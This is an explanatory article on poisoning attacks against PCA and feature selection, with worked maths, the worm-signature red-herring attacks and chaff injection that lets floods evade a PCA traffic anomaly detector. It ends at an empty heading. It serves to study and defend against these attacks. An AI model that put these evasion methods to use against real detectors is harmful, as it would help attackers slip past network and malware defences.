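# Poisoning of feature selection and principal component analysis

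## How covariance, PCA and feature selection depend on the data

Principal component analysis (PCA) and feature selection are two common ways to reduce the number of variables, or "features" in machine learning, in a dataset before fitting a model to it. PCA replaces the original variables with a few weighted combinations of them along which the records differ most. Feature selection keeps some of the original variables unchanged and drops the rest.

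Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data used to compute a model or a data summary. PCA and feature selection are both vulnerable because their results depend on the records. Someone who can add or alter records, or add variables, can therefore change what the method keeps, and every later model uses only what was kept. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for recognising computer worms.

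### Covariance and principal components

The data form a table with n records as rows and p variables as columns. To get the covariance of two variables, we subtract each variable's mean from its values, multiply the two deviations in each record, and average the products. The covariance matrix, written Σ, contains the covariance of every pair of variables, with each variable's variance on the diagonal.

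Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, derive the method from the covariance matrix Σ. A direction is a list of p weights, v, whose squares add up to one, and the variance of the records along it is vᵀΣv. The direction with the largest variance satisfies Σv = λv, so it is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. The stretch factor λ is the eigenvalue, and it equals the variance along that direction. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the first principal component. The second has the next largest eigenvalue and lies at right angles to the first, and so on.

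An analyst keeps only the first k components, which span a subspace. Jolliffe and Cadima mention 70 per cent of the total variance as a common though subjective cut-off. One of their examples uses nine measurements of each of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first component, roughly overall size, accounts for 78.8 per cent of the variance and the second, an aspect of shape, for 16.7 per cent, so two numbers per tooth can replace the nine measurements with little loss.

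The eigengap is the difference between the last eigenvalue that PCA keeps and the first that it drops. It is wide in the teeth data. The other seven components together account for only 4.5 per cent of the variance, so the gap after the second component is at least 12.2 per cent of the total. When the two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small change in the data can change which direction PCA keeps.

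### Why a few records can move a variance

Each record adds to the variance in proportion to the square of its distance from the mean, so one record at distance 10 adds as much as a hundred records at distance 1. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2010), in *Principal Component Analysis with Contaminated Data*, trace the fragility of ordinary PCA to this squared-error criterion. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) describes how outlying points pull the first components towards themselves, so that the components may no longer follow the regular records. A faulty sensor produces such points by accident, but an attacker can choose the direction of the pull, and the obvious choice is one along which the clean data vary little. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023) respond to this danger in *Nearly-Linear Time and Streaming Algorithms for Outlier-Robust PCA* with an algorithm that tolerates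 corrupted records.

Suppose 100 records have mean zero, a variance of 4 along a horizontal axis, a variance of 1 along a vertical axis, and no covariance between the two. The squared values add up to 400 horizontally and 100 vertically, so the first component is horizontal. An attacker injects m points on the vertical axis, half at +a and half at −a. The mean stays at zero and the horizontal sum stays at 400, but the vertical sum grows to 100 + m·a². Both sums are divided by 100 + m to get the variances, so the axis with the larger sum is the first component. The components swap once m·a² exceeds 100·(4 − 1) = 300. Four points at distance 9 are enough, since 4·81 = 324. An analyst who keeps only the first component then discards the horizontal axis, along which the genuine records vary most.

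For n genuine records with eigenvalues λ₁ and λ₂, the rule is

m·a² > n(λ₁ − λ₂).

The squared distances of the attacker's points from the mean must add up to the eigengap multiplied by the number of genuine records, so the attacker needs fewer points if they are farther away. The table shows how many points the attacker needs at different distances in the example. The numbers are even so that the points can be split equally between opposite sides of the mean, leaving it unchanged. The contamination fraction, ε, is the share of all records that the attacker controls.

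| Distance of each point from the mean | Points needed | Contamination fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34 | 25.4% |
| 5 | 14 | 12.3% |
| 9 | 4 | 3.8% |
| 13 | 2 | 2.0% |

If contaminating points can be placed at any distance, even a very small fraction of them can move the PCA estimate arbitrarily far. Ordinary PCA therefore has a breakdown point of zero, where the breakdown point is the smallest contamination fraction that can move an estimate arbitrarily far.

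If the vertical variable is limited to the range from −3 to 3, however, the attacker needs to control a quarter of the dataset. The protection this limit gives depends on the eigengap. If the variances are 1.1 and 1 instead of 4 and 1, the threshold falls from 300 to 10, and two points at distance 3 are enough to pass it.

Poisoning can also affect rules that choose k from the data. In the clean data, the horizontal component accounts for 80 per cent of the variance, so an analyst with a 70 per cent cut-off keeps only that component. Adding four poisoned points at distance 9 makes the variances along the two axes almost equal, so the analyst keeps both components. This does little harm beyond leaving the data two-dimensional. With twelve such points, the vertical component accounts for 73 per cent of the variance, so the analyst keeps it and drops the horizontal one.

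Points on the vertical axis have no effect on the components until they reach the threshold, when the two components swap. Points off the axes turn the components gradually. Suppose the injected points lie on the diagonal, in equal numbers on either side of the mean, and their squared lengths add up to 300. Each squared length splits evenly between the axes, so the two sums of squares become 550 and 250, and the sum of the products rises from 0 to 150. The first component turns by an angle θ with tan 2θ = 2·150 / (550 − 250) = 1, so θ is 22.5 degrees. Diagonal points with half that total squared length, 150, turn it by 13.3 degrees, while points on the vertical axis with the same total would not turn it.

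Whether such a rotation matters depends on what the component is used for. After tilting by 22.5 degrees, the component still captures a variance of 3.56 in the genuine records, 11 per cent less than the original 4. In two dimensions, a rotation by θ reduces the captured variance by (λ₁ − λ₂)·sin²θ, so a narrow eigengap makes a rotation easy to cause but also fairly harmless for someone who only wants to compress the data. The rotation matters more to someone who interprets the direction or uses it to tell normal records from abnormal ones. They would be unlikely to notice it from the usual diagnostic, the first component's share of the variance, which falls only from 80 to 77 per cent in the poisoned data.

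Principal components depend on the units of measurement, as Jolliffe and Cadima explain, so analysts often standardise the variables by dividing each by its standard deviation. This stops the attack along the vertical axis, because both variances are then 1 whatever the attacker adds. But the components of two standardised variables always lie along the two diagonals, and the sign of the correlation determines which comes first. The 100 records have a correlation of zero, so an attacker can determine the order by adding a single pair of points on one diagonal, even close to the mean.

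Four points at distance 9 are easy to see on a scatterplot when the standard deviation is 1, but outliers can be much harder to find when there are many variables. With 10,000 variables, each with noise of variance 1, the small deviations add up and an ordinary record lies about √10,000 = 100 from the mean. Poison points at distance 20, all on one line, are much closer to the mean than the genuine records. Yet if they make up 1 per cent of the data, they add 0.01·400 = 4 to the variance along that line, where noise alone contributes about 1. Xu and colleagues show that two standard outlier measures fail here: distance relative to the overall spread of the data, and how far a record stands out in its most unusual direction. Methods that trim records by these measures can do worse than ordinary PCA because they remove genuine records.

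### The Davis–Kahan bound

With more variables and components, principal angles measure how far one subspace has turned from another. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning* (Li, Lai and Cui, 2019) defines the first as the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only vectors at right angles to those already chosen, until there are k angles. The paper measures damage by the largest angle, which is zero when the subspaces coincide and 90 degrees when the old subspace contains a direction at right angles to everything in the new one.

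The Davis–Kahan bound, which goes back to a theorem of 1970, ties this angle to the eigengap. In words, the sine of the largest principal angle is at most twice the change in the covariance matrix, divided by the eigengap:

sin θ ≤ 2‖Σ′ − Σ‖ / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁).

Here Σ is the clean covariance matrix, with eigenvalues λ, and Σ′ is the poisoned one. The double bars stand for the largest change in variance along any single direction. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) gives the bound in this form, which derives from *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (Yu, Wang and Samworth, 2014). The older Davis–Kahan theorem used the gap between eigenvalues of one matrix and eigenvalues of the other, while the 2014 variant needs the eigenvalues of only one. The two matrices can also be swapped in the formula, so a defender with only the poisoned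 data can use its eigengap.

The bound holds for sums of squares as well as for variances, because both give the same principal components. In the example, diagonal points with a total squared length of 60 give 2·60/300 = 0.4, so the rotation is at most 23.6 degrees, and the actual rotation is 5.7 degrees. Once the total reaches 150, the right-hand side is 1 and the bound no longer limits the rotation.

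Yu and colleagues show that the factor of 2 cannot be removed. If variances of 3 and 1 change to just under 2 and exactly 2, each moves by only about half the original gap, yet the first and second components swap. Changes this small are enough because one variance falls while the other rises. Injected records can only add to a sum of squares, so an attacker limited to injection must close the whole gap by raising the smaller variance. An attacker who can alter existing records can raise the smaller variance and lower the larger one.

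### Filters, wrappers and embedded methods

Feature selection chooses among the variables themselves. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, describe a selection algorithm as a function that takes a dataset and returns a one for each feature it keeps and a zero for each it drops, so as to minimise some criterion. The criterion is computed from the same data, which an attacker may have tampered with. The three main families of methods differ in how they compute it.

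Filters score features from properties of the data, without training a model. *Infinite Feature Selection* (2020) lists variance, correlation and information gain among these properties. In the two-variable example, a filter that ranks by variance reverses its order exactly where PCA does, when m·a² passes 300. A few injected records can also change a correlation substantially. For example, suppose a feature and the outcome are unrelated across 100 records and each has variance 1. Injecting two records in which both equal 5 and two in which both equal −5 raises the sum of products from 0 to 100 and each sum of squares from 100 to 200, so the correlation rises from 0 to 0.5. Filters that score features one at a time also cannot account for redundancy, as *Unsupervised Feature Selection Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) points out.

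Wrappers train a model on each candidate subset of features and measure its performance. They can pick up joint effects that filters overlook, according to *Theoretical Properties of Multivariate Random Forest in Feature Selection* (2026). Each subset requires its own training run, and 20 features already have more than a million subsets, so analysts usually add or remove features step by step. Wrappers are still popular. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of machine learning in surgery, found them in 46 of the 92 studies that reported feature selection, compared with 30 for filters and 23 for embedded methods. If the training and test records come from the same poisoned source, the bad records distort both the models that a wrapper trains and their scores.

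Embedded methods select features while they fit the model. The standard example is LASSO, a linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. It minimises

average of ½(prediction − outcome)² + α(|w₁| + … + |wₚ|),

where the w are the weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty drives many weights to exactly zero, and those features drop out. If the variables have mean zero and the features are uncorrelated with one another, a feature stays in only when its covariance with the outcome is larger than α in absolute value. Suppose α is 0.2 and a feature has no relation to the outcome in 100 records. Two injected records, one with both values at 4 and one with both at −4, lift the covariance to 32/102, or 0.31, and the irrelevant feature enters the model. On real data, in PDF malware detection, Xiao and colleagues brought LASSO close to random choices of features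 with less than 5 per cent poisoned records.

Feature selection can be unstable even without an attacker. *Feature Selection* (2016) warns that with few records and many features, a small perturbation of the training data may give totally different results. An attacker in that situation may cause a change that could have happened by chance, so a defender who sees the selection change has little evidence to tell whether an attack or chance caused it.

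### What an attacker wants, knows and can do

Poisoning takes place during training, whereas in evasion the attacker leaves the trained model alone and disguises an input, such as a malicious file, so that the model misclassifies it. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, notes that poisoning can have long-lasting effects because it corrupts the model itself. Xiao and colleagues describe an attacker who combines the two, first poisoning feature selection so that the model relies on features that are easy to fake, and then faking them.

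That attacker wants an attack to go undetected. Similarly, a spammer may want a filter to overlook a few words typical of the spammer's own mail and otherwise work as before. Security researchers call this an integrity violation. Other attackers want general damage, called an availability violation. In feature selection, this means forcing the choice of features that gives the largest error. NIST considers general damage usually detectable because the standard performance figures drop sharply. Those figures are much less useful for detecting an attacker who needs only one kind of input to get through.

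Attackers may know everything about the dataset, part of it, or nothing. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the data, the list of features and the selection algorithm, and tests under this assumption give an upper limit on the damage. An attacker with limited knowledge collects a similar sample from the same source, works out the poison records on that, and relies on them also working on the real dataset. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) formalises the case of an attacker who must choose the poison records without seeing the data. In the two-variable example, an attacker with full knowledge can compute the threshold of 300 and stop just above it, while one with a similar sample can estimate it. An attacker with neither has to guess the direction and overshoot, which takes more points or more distant ones, and either is easier to notice.

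An attacker can inject new records or alter existing ones. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) distinguishes between injecting attackers who control the features, the outcome values or both. It also points out that a defender who detects the attack may discard the training set, which gives the attacker a reason to limit the attack. Alteration can mean making small changes within fixed bounds or replacing whole records with arbitrary ones, and *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) treats these as separate threat models. Diakonikolas and colleagues assume an attacker close to the worst case, who inspects all the records and replaces up to a fraction ε of them with arbitrary ones.

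An attacker can poison training data without breaking into a system. People who share a spam filter supply its training data whenever they label a message. *SAGE* cites a demonstration by Carlini and colleagues that someone could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a dataset collected from the web, by buying expired domains that it indexes. If a share ε of the data is poisoned, swapping two components requires the poisoned points to lie at a distance a from the mean with a² > (λ₁ − λ₂)(1 − ε)/ε. At 0.01 per cent, that distance is about 100 times the square root of the eigengap, which is possible where the values are unbounded or the gap is very small, and rarely otherwise.

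Some attackers can add features as well as records, for instance when a system builds its feature list from the text or traffic it receives. A new feature adds a row and a column to the covariance matrix and can change the principal components even if no record has an unusual value.

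## Adding misleading features: worm signatures and copied variables

### Red herrings in worm signatures

A worm spreads by sending other computers messages that exploit a flaw in their software. Defenders can block it with a signature, a pattern of bytes that appears in the worm's messages but rarely in other traffic. *Polygraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2005) presents a system that learns signatures for worms that change their code with each copy. Such a worm still has to include a few fixed strings of bytes, called tokens, for the exploit to work. The system builds each signature from several of these tokens.

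One of its methods starts with a pool of messages that a slower detector has labelled as worm traffic. It selects every token that appears in all of them, and the signature blocks only messages that contain all of these tokens. But the worm's author writes those messages and can add tokens that the exploit does not need. *Paragraph* (2006), by the same three researchers, showed that these spurious tokens, or red herrings, enter the signature alongside the real ones. Later copies of the worm evade the signature by leaving the red herrings out.

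In the "dropped" version of the attack, every early message contains the same spurious tokens, for example 400 of them, so they all enter the signature. The worm then leaves out one token, and the signature misses every new copy until the defender captures one and finds that the token was unnecessary. The worm then leaves out another. The false-negative rate, the share of real attacks that a detector misses, stays at 100 per cent until the learner has seen 400 messages. The attacker has to find out when a new signature is in use, but dropping a token late does the attack little harm.

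The randomised version needs no such feedback. Each message includes each of h spurious tokens with probability p. After s messages, about h·pˢ of the tokens have appeared in every one by chance, so they are in the signature. A new message contains all of them with probability p raised to that number, which makes the expected false-negative rate

1 − p^(h·pˢ).

Newsome and colleagues tested this with a real exploit against a web server. The exploit already needed 800 bytes of padding, which they filled with 400 two-byte tokens, so the red herrings did not make the message any longer. The measured rates followed the formula, which gives these values for 400 tokens:

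| Worm messages seen by the learner | p = 0.9 | p = 0.995 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 85% | 33% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 70% | 30% |
| 500 | 0% | 15% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 1% | 14% |

A low p hides nearly every copy at first but soon stops working, while a high p hides fewer copies for much longer.

They also simulated an outbreak among a million vulnerable computers. The defender monitors 1,000 of about 4.3 billion internet addresses and distributes each new signature instantly. Between one captured message and the next, an unblocked worm infects about a thousandth of the vulnerable computers that remain. Without red herrings the defender needs five messages, and the worm reaches 4,990 computers, or 0.5 per cent. With 400 dropped red herrings it reaches 330,000, and with randomised ones at p = 0.999 it reaches 305,000. Real signatures take time to distribute, which would help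 the worm further.

Better labelling would not stop these attacks, because every training message is a genuine worm message with the correct label. According to *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026), poisoning of malware detectors more typically relies on wrong labels, with malicious programs entering the training data labelled as harmless.

Some other ways of choosing tokens resist red herrings better. Hamsa, a later system, stops adding tokens once the signature causes few enough false alarms on harmless traffic. With 400 spurious tokens, p = 0.995 and 100 messages, it missed 5 per cent of worm messages, compared with 70 per cent for Polygraph. Polygraph also has a Bayesian method, which sets its threshold from harmless traffic and adds up the evidence from all the tokens in a message, so red herrings only make a worm look more suspicious.

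Newsome and colleagues found a different attack on the Bayesian method, which uses tokens that occur together in some harmless traffic. Suppose ten such tokens each appear in 5 per cent of harmless messages, and each worm message contains three of the ten, chosen at random. Each token is then six times as common in worm traffic, so the method multiplies a message's score by six for each one it finds. A harmless message with all ten scores 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. If the tokens that the exploit needs occur together in one harmless message in 100,000, a worm message scores 6³ × 100,000, or about 22 million. Any threshold low enough to catch the worm also blocks harmless messages that contain all ten tokens.

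The researchers recommend running the vulnerable program and tracing which bytes make the exploit work. This method is much harder to fool because red herrings don't affect the exploit, but each monitoring point must run the vulnerable software instead of just reading the traffic.

### Limits on any signature learner

Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008), in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, proved that a better learning algorithm cannot entirely avoid the problem. Suppose the true signature has n tokens, and the attacker adds decoys so that each true token belongs to a set of r tokens that the algorithm cannot distinguish. This gives rⁿ possible signatures. The algorithm classifies one message at a time and receives the correct label after each.

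The attacker can force any deterministic algorithm to make at least n·log₂ r mistakes, the number of halvings needed to reduce rⁿ candidates to one. It can force a randomised algorithm to make at least half that many on average. With four true tokens and sets of 16, the deterministic bound is only 16 mistakes. The existing algorithm Winnow comes fairly close to this bound, making at most on the order of n(log r + log n) mistakes.

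The bounds are much worse for a defender who can accept only one kind of mistake. If the algorithm must never block harmless traffic, the attacker can make it miss at least n(r − 1) worm messages, one for each decoy, or 60 in the example. The dropped red herring attack also forces one miss per spurious token. If the algorithm must never miss a worm, the attacker can force at least rⁿ − 1 false alarms, or 65,535. The second bound is larger because a worm message contains all the true tokens and so rules out every decoy it lacks, while a harmless message shows only that at least one true token is missing.

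Venkataraman and colleagues also found conditions that weaken the bounds. If no more than half of the true tokens ever appear together in normal traffic, the bound for algorithms that use a weighted sum of tokens falls to log₂ r, or 4 in the example. The attacker in this model also cannot change the true signature, so a good algorithm eventually finds it.

### Copied variables in PCA

In numerical data, someone who can add variables can add several slightly different copies of the same one. Suppose an analyst standardises all the variables, and m of them are near-copies with correlation ρ between each pair. Consider the direction that gives every copy the same weight, 1/√m. The variance along it is the sum of all the entries in the copies' correlation matrix, divided by m. The matrix has m ones on the diagonal and m(m − 1) other entries equal to ρ, so the variance is

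[m + m(m − 1)ρ] / m = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For positive ρ, this is the largest eigenvalue of the copied group. If the copies are uncorrelated with the honest variables, neither group changes the other's eigenvalues, and PCA ranks all the eigenvalues together. By the same formula, five honest variables with pairwise correlations of 0.5 have a first eigenvalue of 3. Three near-copies with ρ = 0.9 reach 2.8, but four reach 3.7, so their shared component becomes the first. An analyst who keeps one component then loses all five honest variables, and the largest principal angle between the old and new subspaces is 90 degrees. Displacing a weaker component takes fewer copies, since two have a first eigenvalue of 1.9.

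Copying an honest variable rotates the first component toward that variable rather than replacing the component. In the example, each honest variable starts with 20 per cent of the first component's squared weight. If an attacker adds three exact copies of one variable, that variable and its copies together have 68 per cent.

Standardising cancels any rescaling, such as recording a length in centimetres instead of metres, but it does not cancel the effect of copies, because each copy gets a variance of 1 like any other variable. m exact copies affect the records' positions along the components just as a single variable multiplied by √m would, so an attacker can use copies to regain the influence that standardising removed. Removing outlying records does not help either, since every value can be ordinary. These points follow from the algebra, whereas Newsome and colleagues built and ran their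 attack on worm signatures.

### Copied variables in rankings

A filter that scores each variable separately gives an exact copy the same score as the original, so a strong variable and four copies can fill a list of the best five. Methods that fit all the variables together instead tend to split the variable's importance between it and its copies.

LASSO's penalty is the same whether one copy has a weight of 0.6 or two have 0.3 each, so small amounts of noise determine which copy it selects. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, studied two equally good near-copies of a hidden variable and a third, weaker variable. They proved that in large samples, LASSO first selects one of the copies, each with a probability of about one half, and then the weaker variable.

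Copying a strong variable can cause stability selection to drop it. This method runs LASSO on many random halves of the data and keeps the variables that LASSO selects most often. With one added copy, the strong variable and its copy each appear in about 50 per cent of the results, while a weaker variable appears in nearly all of them. A cut-off of 60 per cent therefore removes both copies but keeps the weaker variable. Faletto and Bien also simulated 200 records with ten near-copies of a strong hidden variable, ten weaker variables and 80 irrelevant ones. Many of the weaker variables ranked above the copies, and stability selection predicted worse than plain LASSO at most model sizes.

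The proof and simulation don't involve an attacker, but they suggest an attack similar to the dropped red herring. A copy that tracks a legitimate variable during training has roughly an even chance of replacing it in a LASSO model. An attacker who supplies the copy can change its values once the model is in use.

Ridge regression penalises squared weights, so it shares the weight equally between exact copies of a variable. The elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties, does the same. Sharing lowers the rank of each copy but increases their combined influence. If a standardised variable has covariance c with the outcome and the ridge penalty strength is 1, the variable alone gets a weight of c/2. Four exact copies get c/5 each, or 4c/5 together, because spreading the weight reduces the squared penalty. An analyst who drops variables with small weights may then drop all four.

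A random forest averages many decision trees. One common way to measure a variable's importance is to shuffle its values and see how much the prediction error rises. Shuffling one copy does little damage if the others contain the same information. For m variables with pairwise correlation ρ and the same covariance τ with the outcome, Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, derive an importance of

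2·[τ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)]²,

assuming normally distributed data and a perfectly fitted model. The denominator is the eigenvalue from the PCA calculation, so the copies that dominate PCA drop in this ranking. With ρ = 0.9, each of four copies has about one fourteenth of the importance that the variable would have alone.

In one example, two variables have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and a covariance of 0.7 with the outcome, while four independent variables have a covariance of 0.6 with it. The formula gives an importance of 0.27 for each of the pair and 0.72 for each of the others, so the pair ranks below the other four despite its higher covariance with the outcome. Recomputing the importances after each elimination corrects this, because once one of the pair is removed, the other's importance rises to 0.98 and it ranks first. In a simulation with 200 variables and only slight correlations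 among the relevant ones, the best two-variable models had an average error of 4.2 per cent with recomputed rankings and 23 per cent with a fixed ranking.

Other studies of random forests found that correlated variables gain importance. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, attribute this partly to the trees, which tend to choose correlated variables when they split the data, and partly to the shuffling. Simulations in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (2010) also gave correlated variables a higher share of the importance when they were related to the outcome. The results are compatible because a perfectly fitted model gives no weight to a copy with no effect of its own, but a real forest sometimes splits on the copy instead of the original. A useless copy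 can therefore gain importance at the expense of the original.

Research on data markets does consider people who copy features deliberately. In *A Marketplace for Data*, Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018) discuss paying sellers by the Shapley value, which is a feature's average contribution to accuracy over all subsets of the other features. Two sellers with identical features each receive half the payment. If one of them lists the feature twice, that seller's share rises to two thirds, although the predictions are no better. An experiment in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) found the same effect with datasets of handwritten digits, where the copying party's total rose with each copy and the honest party's fell.

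### Removing duplicates and tracing their source

An attacker who knows the correlation cut-off can get around the usual advice to drop all but one of a group of highly correlated variables by keeping the copies' correlations below it. If the analyst removes variables with correlations above 0.8, four copies with correlations of 0.7 still have an eigenvalue of 3.1, which exceeds the genuine variables' eigenvalue of 3. At a correlation of 0.5 the attacker needs six copies, and at 0.3 eight. A cut-off low enough to stop this would also remove most of the genuine variables in the example, whose correlations are 0.5.

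The analyst also has to decide which copy to keep. One method that Faletto and Bien describe keeps the variable most strongly correlated with the outcome, so an attacker who knows the outcomes could add a copy that correlates slightly more strongly than the original. Their own method groups correlated variables, counts how often LASSO selects any member of a group, and uses a weighted average of the members. This solves vote-splitting, but an attacker's copies can still contribute to the average.

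Knowing where each variable comes from helps with both problems. An analyst can keep the copy from the more trusted source, or limit each source's influence. If one supplier provided all four near-copies in the PCA example, dividing them by √3.7 reduces their largest eigenvalue to 1, the same as for a single variable. But this limit fails if a supplier can register under several names. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) models copying as one participant splitting into two identities. It proves that when a resource adds less value the more resources are already present, a participant paid by the Shapley value never loses by splitting and may gain.

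## Hiding an attack from a network traffic detector

An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, so unlike a signature for a known worm, it can catch attacks nobody has seen before. But an attacker who contributes to the activity it learns from can change what it treats as normal. Between 2008 and 2010, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and Intel showed how to do this to a detector that applies PCA to the traffic on large networks.

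### The PCA detector

A backbone network carries traffic between distant nodes. All the traffic that enters at one node and leaves at another forms a flow, which usually crosses several links. Measuring every flow takes a lot of resources, but routers already count the bytes on each link. *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (Lakhina, Crovella and Diot, 2004) therefore presents a detector that needs only the link counts. Each record covers ten minutes, and each variable is the traffic volume on one link.

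A flood of traffic in one flow adds the same volume to every link the flow crosses. The extra volume can be hard to see on a busy link, even on a graph. But traffic on the links normally rises and falls together over the day, and a flood breaks this pattern. On two backbones with 41 and 49 links, three or four principal components captured most of the variance in link traffic.

To choose how many components to keep, Lakhina and colleagues went through them in order. They stopped at the first one along which some time slot lay more than three standard deviations from the mean, since such a spike suggests an anomaly. In each dataset, the four components before that one span the normal subspace.

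For a new record y, the detector subtracts the mean record μ and then removes the part that lies in the normal subspace. If P is the matrix that removes this part, the remainder P(y − μ) is the residual. The detector raises an alarm when the squared length of the residual exceeds a threshold Q:

‖P(y − μ)‖² > Q.

Double bars around a list of numbers mean its length. The threshold, known as the Q-statistic, depends on the variances along the dropped components and on the assumption that traffic is roughly normally distributed. At the setting used in the tests, about one harmless slot in a thousand should cause an alarm.

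The researchers checked the detector against anomalies they had found separately in flow data. In three weeks of traffic, it caught 21 of 26 large anomalies and raised 11 false alarms in about 3,000 normal slots. They also added large artificial spikes to every flow in turn, and the detector caught at least 90 per cent of these spikes on both networks.

The same paper explains which floods the detector can miss. Let f be a list with a one for each link that a flow crosses and a zero for every other link. A flood of d bytes adds d·f to the record and d·Pf to the residual. The residual of normal traffic can be up to √Q long and may happen to point the opposite way, so detection is certain only if

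d > 2√Q / ‖Pf‖.

The length ‖Pf‖, called the residual rate, is the amount that each extra byte can add to the residual. If f lies inside the normal subspace, the residual rate is zero and the detector cannot detect a flood, however large. PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, so flows that vary a lot tend to lie close to the normal subspace. Consistent with this, Lakhina and colleagues found that the detector missed more spikes in large flows than in small ones.

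Suppose a flow crosses four links, so that f has length 2, and f makes an angle of 60 degrees with the normal subspace. The flow's residual rate is 2·sin 60° = 1.73. If the subspace turns until the angle is 10 degrees, the rate falls to 0.35, and a flood has to be five times as large before detection is certain.

### Outages that PCA learned as normal

The normal subspace can turn towards an anomaly by accident. In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, Ringberg, Soule and colleagues (2007) ran the PCA software written by Lakhina's group on new data from Abilene, a US research network, and Geant, a European one. They used a later version of the method, which measures the spread of internet addresses and port numbers instead of counting bytes.

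In November 2005 an outage silenced 75 of Geant's 77 input links. It produced so much variance that PCA included it in the first few components, and the detector flagged fewer than 13 per cent of the links. Ringberg and colleagues advised operators to remove large anomalies before computing the components, but warned that medium-sized ones could escape removal and still distort the result.

The detector's results were also sensitive to k, the number of components kept. On one Geant dataset, the share of alarms that were false ranged from 3.1 to 15.8 per cent for values of k from two to six. The three-standard-deviation rule gave one component for the Abilene flows, where five worked best, and none for the Abilene routers. The researchers inspected only the alarms the detector raised, so they could not measure how many anomalies it missed.

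### Three rules for adding chaff

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) considers an attacker who has taken over a node and plans a denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic. For a week beforehand, the attacker sends useless traffic, or "chaff", along the flow that the flood will use. The operator retrains the detector every week, so the chaff enters the training data. If the chaff raises the flow's variance enough, the normal subspace turns towards the flow and the later flood leaves only a small residual.

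The attacker in this model can add traffic, called chaff, but cannot delay or discard traffic. Nor can they falsify the link counts, since neighbouring nodes would report different numbers. Every time slot has a record whether or not the attacker sends anything, so chaff alters existing records. The attacker can alter any number of slots, so the main limit is how much traffic they can add before the operator notices.

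The group's fuller study, *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), compares attackers with different amounts of information. An uninformed attacker decides at random in each slot whether to send a fixed amount c of chaff:

a(t) = c or 0.

A locally informed attacker can see the current traffic x(t) on one link at the compromised node and adds chaff only when that link is busy:

a(t) = (max{0, x(t) − m})^β.

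Here m is a cut-off, typically the average traffic, and β sets the strength of the attack. The researchers call this rule Add-More-If-Bigger. For the same amount of chaff, it raises the variance more than the random rule because it adds chaff only when traffic is above the cut-off. Suppose a link carries 80 units in half of the slots and 120 in the other half, so its mean is 100 and its variance is 400. Random chaff of 0 or 20 units with equal probability raises the mean to 110 and the variance to 500. With m = 100 and β = 1, Add-More-If-Bigger adds 20 units to each busy slot and nothing to the others. This also raises the mean to 110, but it raises the variance to 900.

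Chaff also creates covariance between the links of a flow, because it crosses them all at once. If the chaff has variance v and is uncorrelated with the other traffic, it adds L·v to the variance along the direction of a flow with L links, so the same chaff has more effect on a longer flow.

A globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff to any link. No real attacker could do this, but the case gives an idea of how much damage chaff can do.

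### Why the best chaff follows the target flow

The globally informed attacker chooses a table of chaff A, with one row for each time slot and one column for each link, to make the largest possible flood d go undetected. If X is the table of genuine training traffic and y is the traffic at the time of the flood, the problem is to

maximise d subject to ‖P(y + d·f − μ)‖² ≤ Q,

where no entry of A is negative and the entries add up to at most a budget B. The difficulty is that the detector computes P, μ and Q from the poisoned table X + A, so every change in the chaff changes all three. Rubinstein and colleagues could not solve this directly and replaced it with an easier problem in two steps.

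First, they made some simplifying assumptions under which the attacker should maximise ‖Vᵀf‖, the length of the part of f that lies inside the normal subspace. The columns of V are the components that PCA keeps. The squared lengths of the parts of f inside and outside the subspace add up to ‖f‖², so making the first part longer shortens the second and lowers the residual rate.

Second, they assumed that the traffic varies equally in all the directions that PCA keeps and not at all in the others. The length ‖Vᵀf‖ is then proportional to ‖Xf‖, with X measured as deviations from the mean, so the attacker can solve

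maximise ‖(X + A)f‖ with the same limits on A.

Real traffic does not vary equally in these directions, so the solution is only approximate. Its advantage is that it is easy to interpret, because (X + A)f gives the total traffic in each time slot on the links that the target flow crosses. Chaff on any other link is multiplied by zero, so it uses up the budget without increasing this total.

In the simplified problem, it is always better for the attacker to put the chaff on the target flow's own links than to poison a very large flow and then send the flood along a smaller flow that shares some of its links. The second approach is plausible because a few very large flows dominate the principal components.

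The researchers solved the problem numerically, by repeatedly moving A in the direction that increases the objective fastest and then bringing it back within the budget. They started from an A that adds chaff to each slot in proportion to how far the traffic on the target links is above its mean. Add-More-If-Bigger follows almost the same rule, using one link instead of all of them, which helps explain why a locally informed attacker can do nearly as well.

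### Results on Abilene

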